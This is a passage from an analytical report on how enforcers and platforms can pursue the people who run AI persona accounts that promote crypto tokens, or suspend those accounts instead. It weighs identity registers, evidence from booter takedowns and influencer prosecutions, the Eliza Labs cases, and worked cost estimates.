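| Design | Who has the name before any harm | Who can get it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X's link to a human-run account | Possibly nobody, since the public may see only a handle | An enforcer, if the account's records or old posts lead to a name |
| Company register | The company | Anyone who can compel or persuade the company to disclose it |
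| Public listing | Everyone | Everyone |
| Split knowledge | The ministry, which doesn't know about the agent | A legal authority that compels both agencies |

A public listing is best for donors because they can check it before they pay. Split knowledge is better for an operator with lawful reasons to stay anonymous, as long as those reasons don't involve the government.

### Would a dishonest operator register?

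Someone who plans to lie about locked tokens has no reason to give their real name before deploying an agent. A register could end up listing only honest operators, which wouldn't help anyone find the dishonest ones.

The usual reply is that a persona needs a platform to reach followers, an exchange to turn crypto into ordinary money and, in most cases, a vendor to run the model. If these companies refused unregistered agents, a dishonest operator would have to register, find another provider or hide that an agent was involved.

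The platform has the most leverage, since the persona can't easily take its followers elsewhere, but the platform first has to recognise that software is writing the posts. An operator could paste in the model's text by hand, as Ayrey reportedly did early on, or have software control a web browser the way a person would. X bans browser automation and threatens permanent suspension for it, but can act only on the cases it detects. A register that covers only AI agents gives dishonest operators a reason to pass off their accounts as human-written. Requiring a named person for every account that promotes a token, whoever writes the posts, would remove that reason.

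Many exchanges already know their customers' names, but they don't know which customer runs which persona. Exchanges could make that connection by asking for registration, although an operator could still choose an exchange with lax checks. Vendors have less leverage because operators can download a model instead, and a persona that posts jokes about a coin doesn't need the best one available. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

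He and colleagues expect operators to face more pressure to register as more services ask for credentials. That seems right, but the first platforms to refuse unregistered agents would lose most of their bots, including harmless ones such as weather alerts, because few operators would have registered yet.

Platforms could start by letting unregistered accounts post but not publish a wallet address or promote a token. This would cut off a fraudulent account's source of income without affecting joke accounts. The platform could act on the missing registration alone, without having to prove that a post was false. Fundraising fraud would become harder, but the people who commit it might still not be identified.

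### Bought and borrowed identities

A dishonest operator can also register under someone else's name. In their paper, He and colleagues say that every real-name system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect the one they propose to do the same. The fraudster uses payment, pressure or deception to get a real person to pass the identity check. The trace then leads to that person instead of the operator, even though it works as designed.

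Checking each person only once makes it cheaper to register agents under someone else's name. If a fraudster paid a student $500 to pass the face check and then registered 50 agents in the student's name, each agent would cost $10, which is little compared with the $80,000 that the "grow the wallet" operator made. Requiring a new check for every agent would raise the fraudster's cost, but it would also burden every honest operator.

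The student may still be able to say who paid them, and the payment may have left a trail. An enforcer would need independent evidence before accusing the person named, as it would with a match in a vendor's logs or a credential whose keys somebody may have stolen.

Even when the registered name is false, the Center can revoke the credentials of all agents under one reference number, and every service that checks credentials would then reject them. That reaches further than X's rule against ban evasion. He and colleagues say the Center may do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. They haven't settled which agencies qualify or how somebody could appeal.

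### The cost to lawful anonymity

An unmasking order exposes one person, usually after a court has looked at a specific complaint, whereas registration collects everyone's name in advance. If one persona account in a thousand were fraudulent, the register would hold 999 names that enforcers didn't need for every one they did. Those 999 people might include a critic of the government or a satirist whose employer is wary of controversy.

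The names could leak, and officials could find new uses for them. He and colleagues warn that a tracing power meant for serious crime can spread to minor offences and routine surveillance. Courts that follow *Dendrite* try to give an anonymous speaker notice and a chance to object, but under the Chinese design neither agency tells people that an authority has traced them. Face checks also fail more often for some demographic groups, which could shut out people who have done nothing wrong.

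He and his colleagues reply that companies can abuse names too, and that their design keeps names away from companies. They think a system like theirs is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities, and they decline to say whether courts in China do.

A broad registration law would face constitutional trouble in the United States. In *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required a permit to promote a cause door to door. The village said the rule helped prevent fraud, and the Court suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have been easier to defend. By analogy, a law that required names only from accounts that ask for money or promote a token would have a better chance of being upheld than one covering every AI character.

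### The evidence so far

In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that it was too early to say whether agent-identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale. They pointed to the cost, the difficulty of fitting the schemes into existing systems, and the risk that people would tamper with or evade them. They also warned that overly broad tracking of AI models could expose legitimate users and researchers to surveillance.

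By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus included "traceable identity" among its ten principles for managing agents. It still listed the infrastructure for identifying agents as a research priority, and it cautioned that the evidence for the ten principles varied considerably.

The paper on China's system contains no measurements, but He and colleagues promise to report later how many agents people have registered, how much misuse has occurred and how often authorities have traced someone. Some figures may appear only as ranges, or not at all, because they are government data. The researchers also commit not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could equally mean that few people use the system. To judge whether registration works against fraudulent personas, an enforcer would also need to know how many of those personas were registered, and how often a trace reached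 the real operator instead of someone paid to pass the identity check.

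## Evidence from earlier campaigns against people and against services

There is no direct evidence yet on whether pursuing the operators of persona agents works, because there appear to have been no prosecutions or judgments. The nearest comparisons are campaigns against websites that sell cyberattacks, a harassment forum, a network that resold access to AI services, and influencers who promoted investments illegally.

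Campaigns like these can stop the person or service they target and deter other people from trying the same thing, but either effect can happen without the other. If a court jailed the operator in the "grow the wallet" case but nobody switched off the server, other operators might be deterred while the agent kept promoting its coin. If X suspended the persona instead, that account would stop posting, but the next operator would learn only that X sometimes suspends accounts. Most of the available studies count attacks or posts across a whole market or community, so their results combine the two effects.

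### Arrests, sentences, takedowns and adverts

A "booter" is a website that charges customers $10 to $20 a month to flood their chosen targets' internet connections with traffic until the connections fail. Customers need little technical skill, and some use booters to knock opponents out of online games. Running a booter is illegal in most countries. Like fundraising personas, booters are cheap to set up and have to attract attention to make money.

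*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured how attack numbers changed after different kinds of police action. The researchers used decoy computers that look useful for amplifying an attack. When a booter tried to bounce traffic off a decoy, the decoy recorded the victim's address. The researchers also collected the running attack totals that booters publish on their sites.

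They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. They found five, each matching a widely reported event. The last column of the table gives the size of each fall multiplied by its length. For example, a 30% fall lasting 13 weeks prevents about as many attacks as stopping all of them for 3.9 weeks.

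| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section and bans booter adverts (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A UK court gives a teenager a suspended sentence over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the domain of Webstresser, the biggest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
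| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Court sentences have the least consistent record. The fall in attacks after the Mirai sentence was the deepest of the five, but other events may have been disrupting the market at the time, and attacks on France and Russia didn't fall significantly. In April 2017 a British court gave the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, 24 months in custody, but none of the five falls corresponds to that sentence. No more booters than usual closed after reports of sentencing, so Collier and colleagues think any effect was on customers rather than operators.

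Taking down a single booter, even the biggest, had only a short effect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

The FBI's December 2018 operation did much better. It took seven services offline at once and closed two of the three largest. The arrests and seizures happened together, so the data can't separate their effects. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to work, but note that an arrest should at least prevent the same person from starting again the next day. One of the closed booters was back by March under a similar name. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) studied the same operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic records from internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and that one booter soon continued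 at a new web address.

The closure of the HackForums section had the longest effect, which complicates the case for pursuing people. The forum's owner closed it after a phone call with an FBI agent, and customers lost the place where they found and compared booters. That is closer to a platform banning a type of promotion than to a prosecution. But the closure followed two well-publicised rounds of arrests in the previous two months, so it may not account for all of the effect.

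The cheapest measure was advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the US rose faster than before. UK growth resumed after August. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, although similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

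Collier and colleagues are rightly careful about claiming cause and effect. They looked for falls in attacks first and then for events to explain them, and with about a dozen publicised events in under three years, a coincidental match is quite possible. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. Attacks fell clearly in the US and Germany after the Webstresser arrests but not in Russia, where operators and customers have less reason to fear extradition. Another limitation is that the decoys detect only one family of attacks, and some booters seem to have switched to another after December 2018.

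### How quickly the sites came back

Four years later the police tried again on a larger scale. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US prosecutors charged six people and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In May 2023 the authorities seized 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized once.

Vu and colleagues tracked the results using two years of attack records from four sources, visits to the seized addresses, and the booters' Telegram channels.

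| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Individual booters suffered far more than the market as a whole. Most of those that came back used nearly the same name, but their new addresses got 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway, partly because new booters opened. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

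Even six weeks may overstate the seizures' effect, because attacks sometimes fall around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sources recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat the fall after the first wave as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

The 23 booters that never returned are better evidence that pressure can make an operator stop. Some messages in their Telegram channels suggest why. One described the income as illegal, risky and unlikely to last. Another offered the booter's source code for sale, which could have let someone else start a booter after that operator quit. The study doesn't show how many operators quit because they feared arrest and how many simply didn't want to rebuild.

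One user's program was still sending attack requests to a booter months after it was seized. Vu and colleagues think the program probably belonged to a reseller who hadn't noticed that the service was gone.

The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The NCA ran fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and forum users began warning each other about traps. The FBI similarly created a crypto token, NexFundAI, to investigate market manipulation. This suggests that operators and promoters of persona coins could also become unsure whom they are dealing with.

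### Removing a forum but not its owner

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns against trans and autistic people, among others. In August 2022 a forum member sent police a false report that a Canadian trans activist had committed murder. The activist started a campaign on Twitter to get technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare had protected the forum from attacks like those that booters sell. It stopped protecting it on 3 September, and several other companies followed.

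Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, compared the forum's posts, users and web traffic before and after that date, using data from July to December 2022. By 18 September all of the forum's addresses were down. It returned on 27 September, disappeared for another week in late October, and then mostly stayed online. Members talked on Telegram during the outages and quickly returned when the forum was back online.

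The forum was about half as active afterwards. Around 87% of casual members left, but half of the core members stayed. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and for their first few weeks their posts were more abusive than those of existing members. The campaigners lost interest within weeks, but the owner kept finding new suppliers and eventually used a hosting company he had founded himself. The forum's activity returned to its old level at one point after the study period. The researchers had no data on offline harassment, so they couldn't tell whether the victims were any safer.

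Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that going after a dispersed community's suppliers one by one probably won't work unless somebody arrests, restrains or deters its key maintainers. This supports pursuing the person behind an account, but they infer it from the failure of action against suppliers, since nobody took the forum's owner to court as part of this campaign. Their conclusion fits an earlier episode in 2017, when the owner took the forum offline himself for 19 days because people were harassing his family. Harassment is obviously no model for enforcers, but that outage lasted longer than either complete outage in 2022 and took only one person's decision.

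### Suing people before naming them

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in Virginia. It alleged that a network it calls Storm-2139 had collected customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services, altered what those services would produce and sold access to others. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on hacking, copyright and trademark statutes, among others.

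The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, and the filings became public in January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that people in the group's channels then speculated about who the John Does were and posted what they believed was one member's real name and LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails blaming particular members, and some of these emails seemed to come from inside the network.

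On 27 February, Microsoft named four defendants in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the identities of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Members of the network therefore started to turn on each other before Microsoft had publicly named anyone. They were reacting to the lawsuit and the loss of the website, and there is no comparable record of what they did after the naming. Microsoft calls the deterrent effect "powerful", but it is the claimant, and it gives no figures on how much access the network sold before and after.

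The emails may be the most useful result for an enforcer facing a pseudonymous group. A lawsuit against unknown people can prompt someone to identify them, though a lone operator has no partners who could do so. If Ana, Ben and Cara ran a persona together, Cara might well write to the lawyers first, but her account would need checking because she would have a strong motive to blame the other two.

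### The UK's campaign against financial influencers

The Financial Conduct Authority has used the UK's restriction on financial promotions several times to act against influencers. In May 2024 it charged nine people over @holly_fxtrends, an Instagram account that promoted foreign-exchange trading, according to Coyle's *UK reality-TV 'finfluencers' sentenced over illegal investment promotions* (2026). By October it was interviewing twenty influencers under caution, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA cracks down on illegal finfluencers* (2024).

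A joint operation by nine regulators from six countries followed in June 2025. Lewis Silkin's *First court appearance for three finfluencers charged in FCA-led global crackdown* (2025) lists arrests, interviews, cease-and-desist letters and more than 650 takedown requests. The FCA (2025) announced that three people it had charged as part of the operation pleaded not guilty at their first hearing.

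Seventeen regulators took part in the next round, in April 2026. In the UK, the FCA (2026) obtained a guilty plea from Aaron Chalmers, of the reality show Geordie Shore, and started proceedings against two more people. It sent four warning letters, published 34 warning alerts, updated 14 others, and asked platforms to take down 120 accounts.

The clearest outcome came in February 2026, 21 months after the charges, when seven of the original nine defendants were sentenced. All seven had pleaded guilty. The largest fine was £3,750, according to the FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions*. MPA's *Sanctions add to growing regulatory scrutiny of online promotions* (2026) reports that one defendant received an absolute discharge, a conviction with no punishment. Five fines totalled £7,082, and the seven also had to pay about £14,400 in costs. They had 4.5 million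 Instagram followers between them, according to Frost's *Reality TV 'finfluencers' sentenced*, so the fines came to about £1.57 per thousand followers.

Including Chalmers's plea, the regulator had at least eight guilty pleas from influencers by April 2026. Whether the campaign reduced illegal promotion is less clear. The drop from 650 takedown requests to 120 doesn't show that it did, because the number of requests depends on how hard a regulator looks, and the larger figure covers a joint operation.

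In the April figures, the accounts that the FCA wanted removed had carried 1,267 illegal adverts, which reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts. Of these adverts, 66% came from firms or people already on the FCA's public Warning List. The figures cover only Meta's platforms. They show that a published warning often fails to stop the person it names, but they don't give a failure rate, because anyone who stopped after a warning would have had no adverts to find, and a regulator that searches for names on its own list will find many of them.

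### What carries over to persona agents

The loss of visitors is probably the result that applies best to persona accounts. Booters came back within days but still lost most of their traffic, even though their customers wanted a practical service that any working booter could provide. A persona's followers want a particular character, so the operators of a copy under a new handle would have to convince them that it was the real one while impostors made the same claim.

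Publicity from enforcement could also temporarily help the target. The day after Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, traffic to the forum doubled, and searches for it rose sevenfold. A dramatic suspension or a lawsuit against a well-known operator might likewise raise a memecoin's price for a few days, and an operator who held the coin could sell while the price was up.

A six-week interruption achieves little against a market that has run for years, but it could be effective against a single coin. An operator who lost the first six weeks of a rise like GOAT's might never get another chance with the same token, although they could issue a new one.

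Copying makes it harder to reduce the total number of fraudulent personas. New booters replaced closed ones within weeks, even though a booter needs attack servers, a payment system and some customer support. A persona needs much less, so removing one operator probably reduces the supply of personas even less than it reduced the supply of booters.

Deterring other people therefore matters more for personas, and the booter evidence on deterrence is mixed. The second round of seizures did not deter operators who had kept going after the first. The adverts do seem to have deterred people who hadn't started yet. Collier and colleagues think this is because many young customers believed booting was more or less legal. Someone installing an agent framework for the first time may similarly believe that whatever the AI posts is the AI's responsibility. A warning shown to people searching for token-launching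 tools would be cheap to try, but nobody knows whether would-be operators would respond as booter customers did.

Small penalties are unlikely to deter anyone who expects to make a lot of money. The operator in the "grow the wallet" case made $80,000, many times the largest fine in the UK influencer case. The comparison is a little unfair, because the influencers admitted to unauthorised promotion, not fraud, which carries much heavier sentences. But a would-be operator who reads about the influencer case will probably remember how small the fines were.

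The comparison is weakest when the operator leaves. When a booter's operator quit, the site normally closed, so researchers could reasonably count that as a success. An operator who is scared into abandoning a persona may leave it posting until the prepaid server or model credit runs out. A sealed agent that pays its own bills may have no maintainer left to restrain, and the advice from the Kiwi Farms study no longer applies.

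Researchers could separate the two effects more easily for personas than for booters. They could check an agent's posts and wallet to see whether it stopped posting and selling after action against its operator. They could then count how many new accounts began promoting tokens in the following weeks, and compare that with the number on a platform or in a country where nobody had heard about the case.

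## Choosing between acting against a person and suspending the account

An enforcer with an open case can't wait for better studies of deterrence. Once it knows who runs the agent, it can choose from seven main measures and combine any of them with a suspension. Some can stop the agent, while others only penalise the person.

The table compares the seven with suspending the persona's account. The times are rough estimates for an operator who lives somewhere with a cooperative court.

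| Measure | Speed | Proof needed | Reversible? | Does it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the persona's account | Minutes to days | The platform's own view that the account broke a rule | Yes, though followers may not come back | On that platform only |
| Warning letter | A day | A reasonable belief that something is wrong | Yes | Only if the operator obeys |
| Closing all the person's platform accounts | Hours to days on each platform | A broken rule, plus evidence that the accounts belong to the same person | Mostly | On those platforms, until the person opens new accounts |
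| Closing the model vendor account | Hours, once the vendor has found the customer | A breach of the vendor's terms | Yes | Until the operator connects another model |
| Asset freeze | Hours to weeks | A good early case, and usually a risk that the money will disappear | Yes, though the owner may miss a chance to sell | No, unless the agent can't pay its bills |
| Injunction to switch off the agent or hand over keys | Days for a temporary order, often over a year for a final one | A likely win for a temporary order, full civil proof for a final one | The order is, but a deleted key is gone | Yes, if the person can carry it out |
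| Repayment | Months to years | Full civil proof, unless the parties settle | Rarely, once the victims have the money | No |
| Prosecution | Often more than a year | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | An appeal can overturn a conviction but can't give back time in prison | Not by itself, though police may seize the server |

### Using the measures

A warning letter is cheap to send, and a careless operator may comply with it, but a dishonest one may respond by emptying the wallet. If an exchange holds the money and could freeze it, the enforcer should arrange the freeze before sending the letter.

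No single company can close all of a person's accounts, since X, for example, has no power over Telegram. Closing a person's accounts also removes the obvious place for them to post a correction. A platform that wants an operator to tell followers that the tokens were never locked could leave the operator's personal account open until they have posted the correction.

A model vendor can cut off the character's supply of new text on every platform at once, which no social media company can do. But if the operator uses a settings file like the one in Base's guide, they may only have to replace one key to switch to another vendor.

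Whether a court will freeze assets depends heavily on what the claimant asks for. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to preserve money for damages. Claimants have a better chance if they argue that particular assets in the wallet rightfully belong to them. English courts are more willing to freeze assets, but the claimant needs a good arguable case and evidence of a real risk that the defendant will hide or spend the money, and usually has to promise compensation if the freeze turns out to be unjustified. In either country, an order addressed only to the operator doesn't physically prevent a transfer, but an exchange or stablecoin issuer can block one, so the enforcer should send the order there too.

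An injunction is the only measure in the table that can directly require someone to turn the agent off. A US federal court can grant a temporary order without hearing from the operator, normally for up to 14 days, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Token buyers may find that hard to show because courts usually assume money can make up for a financial loss. The FTC has an easier test because it doesn't have to show irreparable harm. An operator who disobeys can face daily fines or jail until they comply.

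An operator who is ordered to hand over a wallet's secret key can keep a copy. A safer order would require the operator to transfer the funds to a new wallet that a court-appointed receiver controls.

Legal action can take years and still fail, even when the defendant's identity is known. The SEC sued Nader Al-Naji, founder of the crypto project BitClout, in July 2024. In March 2026, the SEC (2026) announced that it was dropping the case with prejudice, which means it can't sue him again on the same claims. Federal prosecutors had already dropped a wire fraud charge in February 2025, according to Catenaa's *SEC Drops Fraud Case Against BitClout Founder*. Officials referred to the work of a new SEC group on crypto policy, so the civil case may have ended because the agency's priorities changed. The risk of such a change, which an enforcer can't control, is a reason not to rely on one slow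 measure.

### Eliza Labs v. X Corp.

In June 2025, X suspended the accounts of Shaw Walters and the company he founded, Eliza Labs, which is behind the Eliza agent framework.

The public explanation came almost entirely from Walters and his company. CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* reports their claim that X first invited them to collaborate. After meetings at its headquarters in February, they say, X told them to buy a $600,000-a-year enterprise licence, although they were already paying it more than $20,000 a year. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) adds that they refused and X then suspended them without warning.

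X also sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. Eliza Labs and Walters say they complied and spent the summer answering X's technical questions, hoping to get their accounts back. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* reports that they accuse X of using the answers to help its sister company xAI build Ani, an AI companion released in July. If they did comply, X's actions gave other operators little reason to obey a similar letter.

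On 27 August they sued X in San Francisco, alleging that it had illegally used its monopoly power to exclude a competitor. They asked for their accounts back, triple damages, and a declaration that section 230 didn't protect X. According to Law Commentary, they also wanted the court to stop X from blocking links to the company's website and its code on GitHub.

The court records contain more about X's procedural position than about its reasons. X asked the California court to send the case to Texas, and won in October 2025. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports the judge's finding that X's terms of service contained a valid clause on where users could sue, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to override it. X had replaced California with Texas in its terms only in November 2024, according to Transnational Litigation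 Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024).

The case ended two months later. On 23 December the two sides told the Texas court that they had agreed to drop all claims (MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025)). Six days later, the judge granted Eliza Labs' own motion to dismiss its antitrust claims with prejudice, so it can't bring them again (MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025)). The joint decision to end the case suggests a deal, though MLex reports no terms. No court decided whether X had suspended the accounts for breaking a rule, refusing to pay or competing with xAI.

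### Suspending people without giving reasons

Since X didn't publish its reasons, other operators couldn't learn from the case what to avoid. Operators might label their bots if they see an account suspended for running undisclosed ones, but if the suspension looks like a dispute over a licence fee, they learn to pay the fee or leave X.

US law puts little pressure on X to explain its suspensions. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California held that section 230 protected X from claims over a suspended account, even though the user alleged that an AI system had chosen the account for suspension (Morrison Foerster (2025)). Eliza Labs argued that this protection didn't apply to its own suspension because it was a business tactic rather than content moderation, but the case ended before a court ruled on the argument. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to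 give suspended users a reason, except for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume.

Reasons also matter because platforms make mistakes. On 9 October 2025 X suspended Bankr, an AI agent that trades crypto for people who send it text commands, and restored it within hours without an official explanation. Telegram had suspended it too. The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025) reports that Bankr's founder directed users to Farcaster and other services where the agent still worked. The suspension therefore did the operator little harm. Its quick reversal suggests X may have suspended the account by mistake or given in to the users demanding its return.

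Failing to explain a suspension does more damage when the platform suspends a person than when it suspends a persona, because readers may assume the person was dishonest. The lack of explanation is hardest to defend if the platform sells a competing product. X could have avoided much suspicion by naming the rule and the posts that broke it, and by having someone with no role in xAI's products review the decision.

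### The token holders' lawsuit against the same project

In April 2026 a token buyer, Gorka Pikabea, brought a proposed class action in New York against Eliza Labs, Walters, another individual and the project's DAO. The same people had now faced both suspension and legal action, which allows an unusually direct comparison, although X and the token holders had different complaints.

The project had launched in October 2024 as ai16z, a venture fund that an AI agent was supposed to manage. The buyers alleged in their lawsuit that Walters and other insiders really controlled it, and that a later exchange of old tokens for new ones had diluted existing holders, who received only 60% of the new supply. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists six legal claims, covering deceptive practices, false advertising, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. None of them was fraud,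 so the buyers could avoid most of the difficulty of proving intent. They also asked for a constructive trust, under which a court treats property as belonging in fairness to the claimant. Such a request can make a freeze easier to get after *Grupo Mexicano*.

The defendants settled within about 15 weeks. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that they handed over the rest of the treasury and their available funds to a group of holders. Walters announced the foundation was closing and that he would never launch another token linked to Eliza. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it.

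The lawsuit recovered at least some money, whereas X's suspension had repaid nobody. The lawsuit also ended the project's support for its token but left the open-source framework in place. The holders' share may have been small, because the complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses and the project had little left when it settled. Walters's promise about future tokens is only a post on X, so a court couldn't enforce it unless the settlement contains the same promise.

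Neither measure caused the token's collapse. According to the complaint, the price had fallen 92% from its peak by March 2025, three months before the suspension. The speed of the settlement is a poor guide to other cases, because Walters used his real name and his company had a treasury. The allegations were never tested at trial, so the defendant could equally have been innocent and settled because the money ran out.

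### A worked calculation

Suppose an agent takes $10,000 a day from followers and would continue for 180 days if nobody intervened. Suspending the account stops the agent for 30 days, after which the operator returns under a new handle and makes as much per day as before. Legal action has no effect until day 90, when 90 days and $900,000 of losses remain. There is a 50% chance of identifying the operator and, if that works, a 60% chance that the operator can stop the agent.

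| Choice | Calculation | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend only | 30 × $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Pursue only | 50% × 60% × $900,000 | $270,000 |
| Do both | $300,000 + $270,000 | $570,000 |
| Do both, but the suspension alerts the operator and cuts the chance of identification to 30% | $300,000 + (30% × 60% × $900,000) | $462,000 |

The $270,000 is an average. In any one case, pursuing the person saves either $900,000 or, more likely, nothing. An enforcer that brings one case a year should take that risk more seriously than one that brings fifty.

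Pursuit alone saves more than suspension alone when the chance of finding the operator, multiplied by the chance that the operator can stop the agent, is more than one third, because a third of $900,000 is $300,000. If there is a 60% chance that the operator can stop the agent, the enforcer needs a better than 56% chance of finding them. If the agent is probably sealed, and the chance that anyone can stop it is only 30%, pursuit saves less than suspension even if the enforcer is certain to find the operator.

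The result also depends on when pursuit takes effect. The next table changes only that date.

| Day on which pursuit takes effect | Pursue only | Do both, without alerting the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| 80 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 90 | $270,000 | $570,000 |
| 105, about as long as the Eliza class action took to settle | $225,000 | $525,000 |
| 180 or later | $0 | $300,000 |

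A ten-day difference is enough to make pursuing the operator without suspending the account as good as suspension alone. A prosecution that takes 21 months, the time between charge and sentence in the UK influencer case, saves nothing here unless the police seize the server or a court restricts the operator earlier.

Some of the example's other assumptions favour pursuit and others favour suspension. It assumes that the operator recovers the persona's full income after a suspension, although booters that came back after a police seizure usually lost most of their visitors. If the persona returned with half its income, suspension alone would save $1,050,000. The example also assumes that pursuit leads to no repayment. If an operator who can stop the agent could also return half of the $900,000 taken before day 90, the expected benefit of pursuit would rise from $270,000 to $405,000. The sums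 leave out deterrence, legal costs and the harm of accusing the wrong person, because any figure for those would be a guess.

### The order of action

Acting against the person and suspending the account is better than doing either alone in every version of the example where action against the person takes effect before day 180. The remaining question is which to do first.

1. Preserve the records. The enforcer should save the posts and wallet addresses itself, then ask the platform, the exchange and any known vendor or hosting company to keep theirs. This takes hours or days, and none of these companies needs to tell the operator.
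2. Suspend the account if followers are losing money now. If the enforcer knows where the money is and has grounds for a freeze, the freeze should take effect first, ideally on the same day. The platform can name the rule that the account broke without mentioning the investigation.
3. Pursue the person, beginning with whatever could stop the agent. An order to switch it off comes before a claim for repayment, and both can usually proceed while a prosecutor prepares charges.

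Preserving records before suspending the account adds little to the losses. If the agent takes the same amount of money every day, a 30-day suspension prevents the same loss whether it starts on day 1 or day 3. But real personas may take most of their money early, since a coin can rise as fast as GOAT did, so the delay should be days rather than weeks.

If nobody is losing money, the enforcer can hold off on suspending the account for now. When a persona only posts jokes about a coin its operator stopped selling months ago, the earlier sales may still justify an investigation, but suspending the account would protect hardly anyone.

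### When to pursue the person before suspending the account

The order should change when a suspension would destroy more value than it saves. In the worked example, alerting the operator costs the investigation $108,000, much less than the $300,000 the suspension saves. The suspension would be worthwhile even if it completely ruined the investigation.

Now suppose the enforcer has a 90% chance of finding the operator and a 90% chance that the operator can stop the agent, but suspending early would cut the first chance to 40%. Suspending at once and then pursuing the operator saves an expected $624,000, while pursuing without suspending saves $729,000. Suspending the account as soon as the operator is identified would be better still, because the enforcer could then get most of the benefit of both pursuit and suspension. But followers would lose money during the wait that an immediate suspension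 would have protected, so an enforcer should set a suspension date in advance and keep to it.

Three situations are likely to favour waiting:

- An exchange is about to reveal the name behind a withdrawal, and a warning could lead the operator to abandon that account.
- The investigator needs the persona to answer a message, for instance to plant a marker that the model vendor can search for. A suspended account can't reply.
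- A court is about to decide on a freeze, and the operator could move the wallet's contents in minutes.

A platform acting alone should rarely pursue the people behind an account before suspending it. Unless an authority has asked it to wait, it gains little from leaving a harmful account open.

### Signs that a measure is failing

The quickest way to test whether a suspension worked is to check the wallet. If donations and token sales continue at the same rate a week after the account disappears, the followers have found the agent somewhere else, as Bankr's users could. The enforcer should then ask the other platforms and the model vendor to act rather than wait for the operator to return to X.

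Pursuing a person takes longer to fail than suspending an account, so it needs a review date. In the worked example, each day after day 90 reduces the expected saving by $3,000. If the investigation is costing more than its remaining chance of success is worth, the enforcer should spend the money on repeated suspensions or another case. An investigation is probably stuck if each disclosure reveals only another intermediary, especially once the next company has deleted its logs.

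An enforcer can also test whether the person it has found has control by asking them to post an agreed code from the persona's account or sign a message with the wallet's key. Someone who wants to cooperate but can't do either may be the wrong person, or may have lost control of the agent. If the agent keeps posting after a court has ordered its operator to stop it, the enforcer must quickly find out whether the operator is refusing or unable to comply, because only a refusal justifies jail or daily fines.

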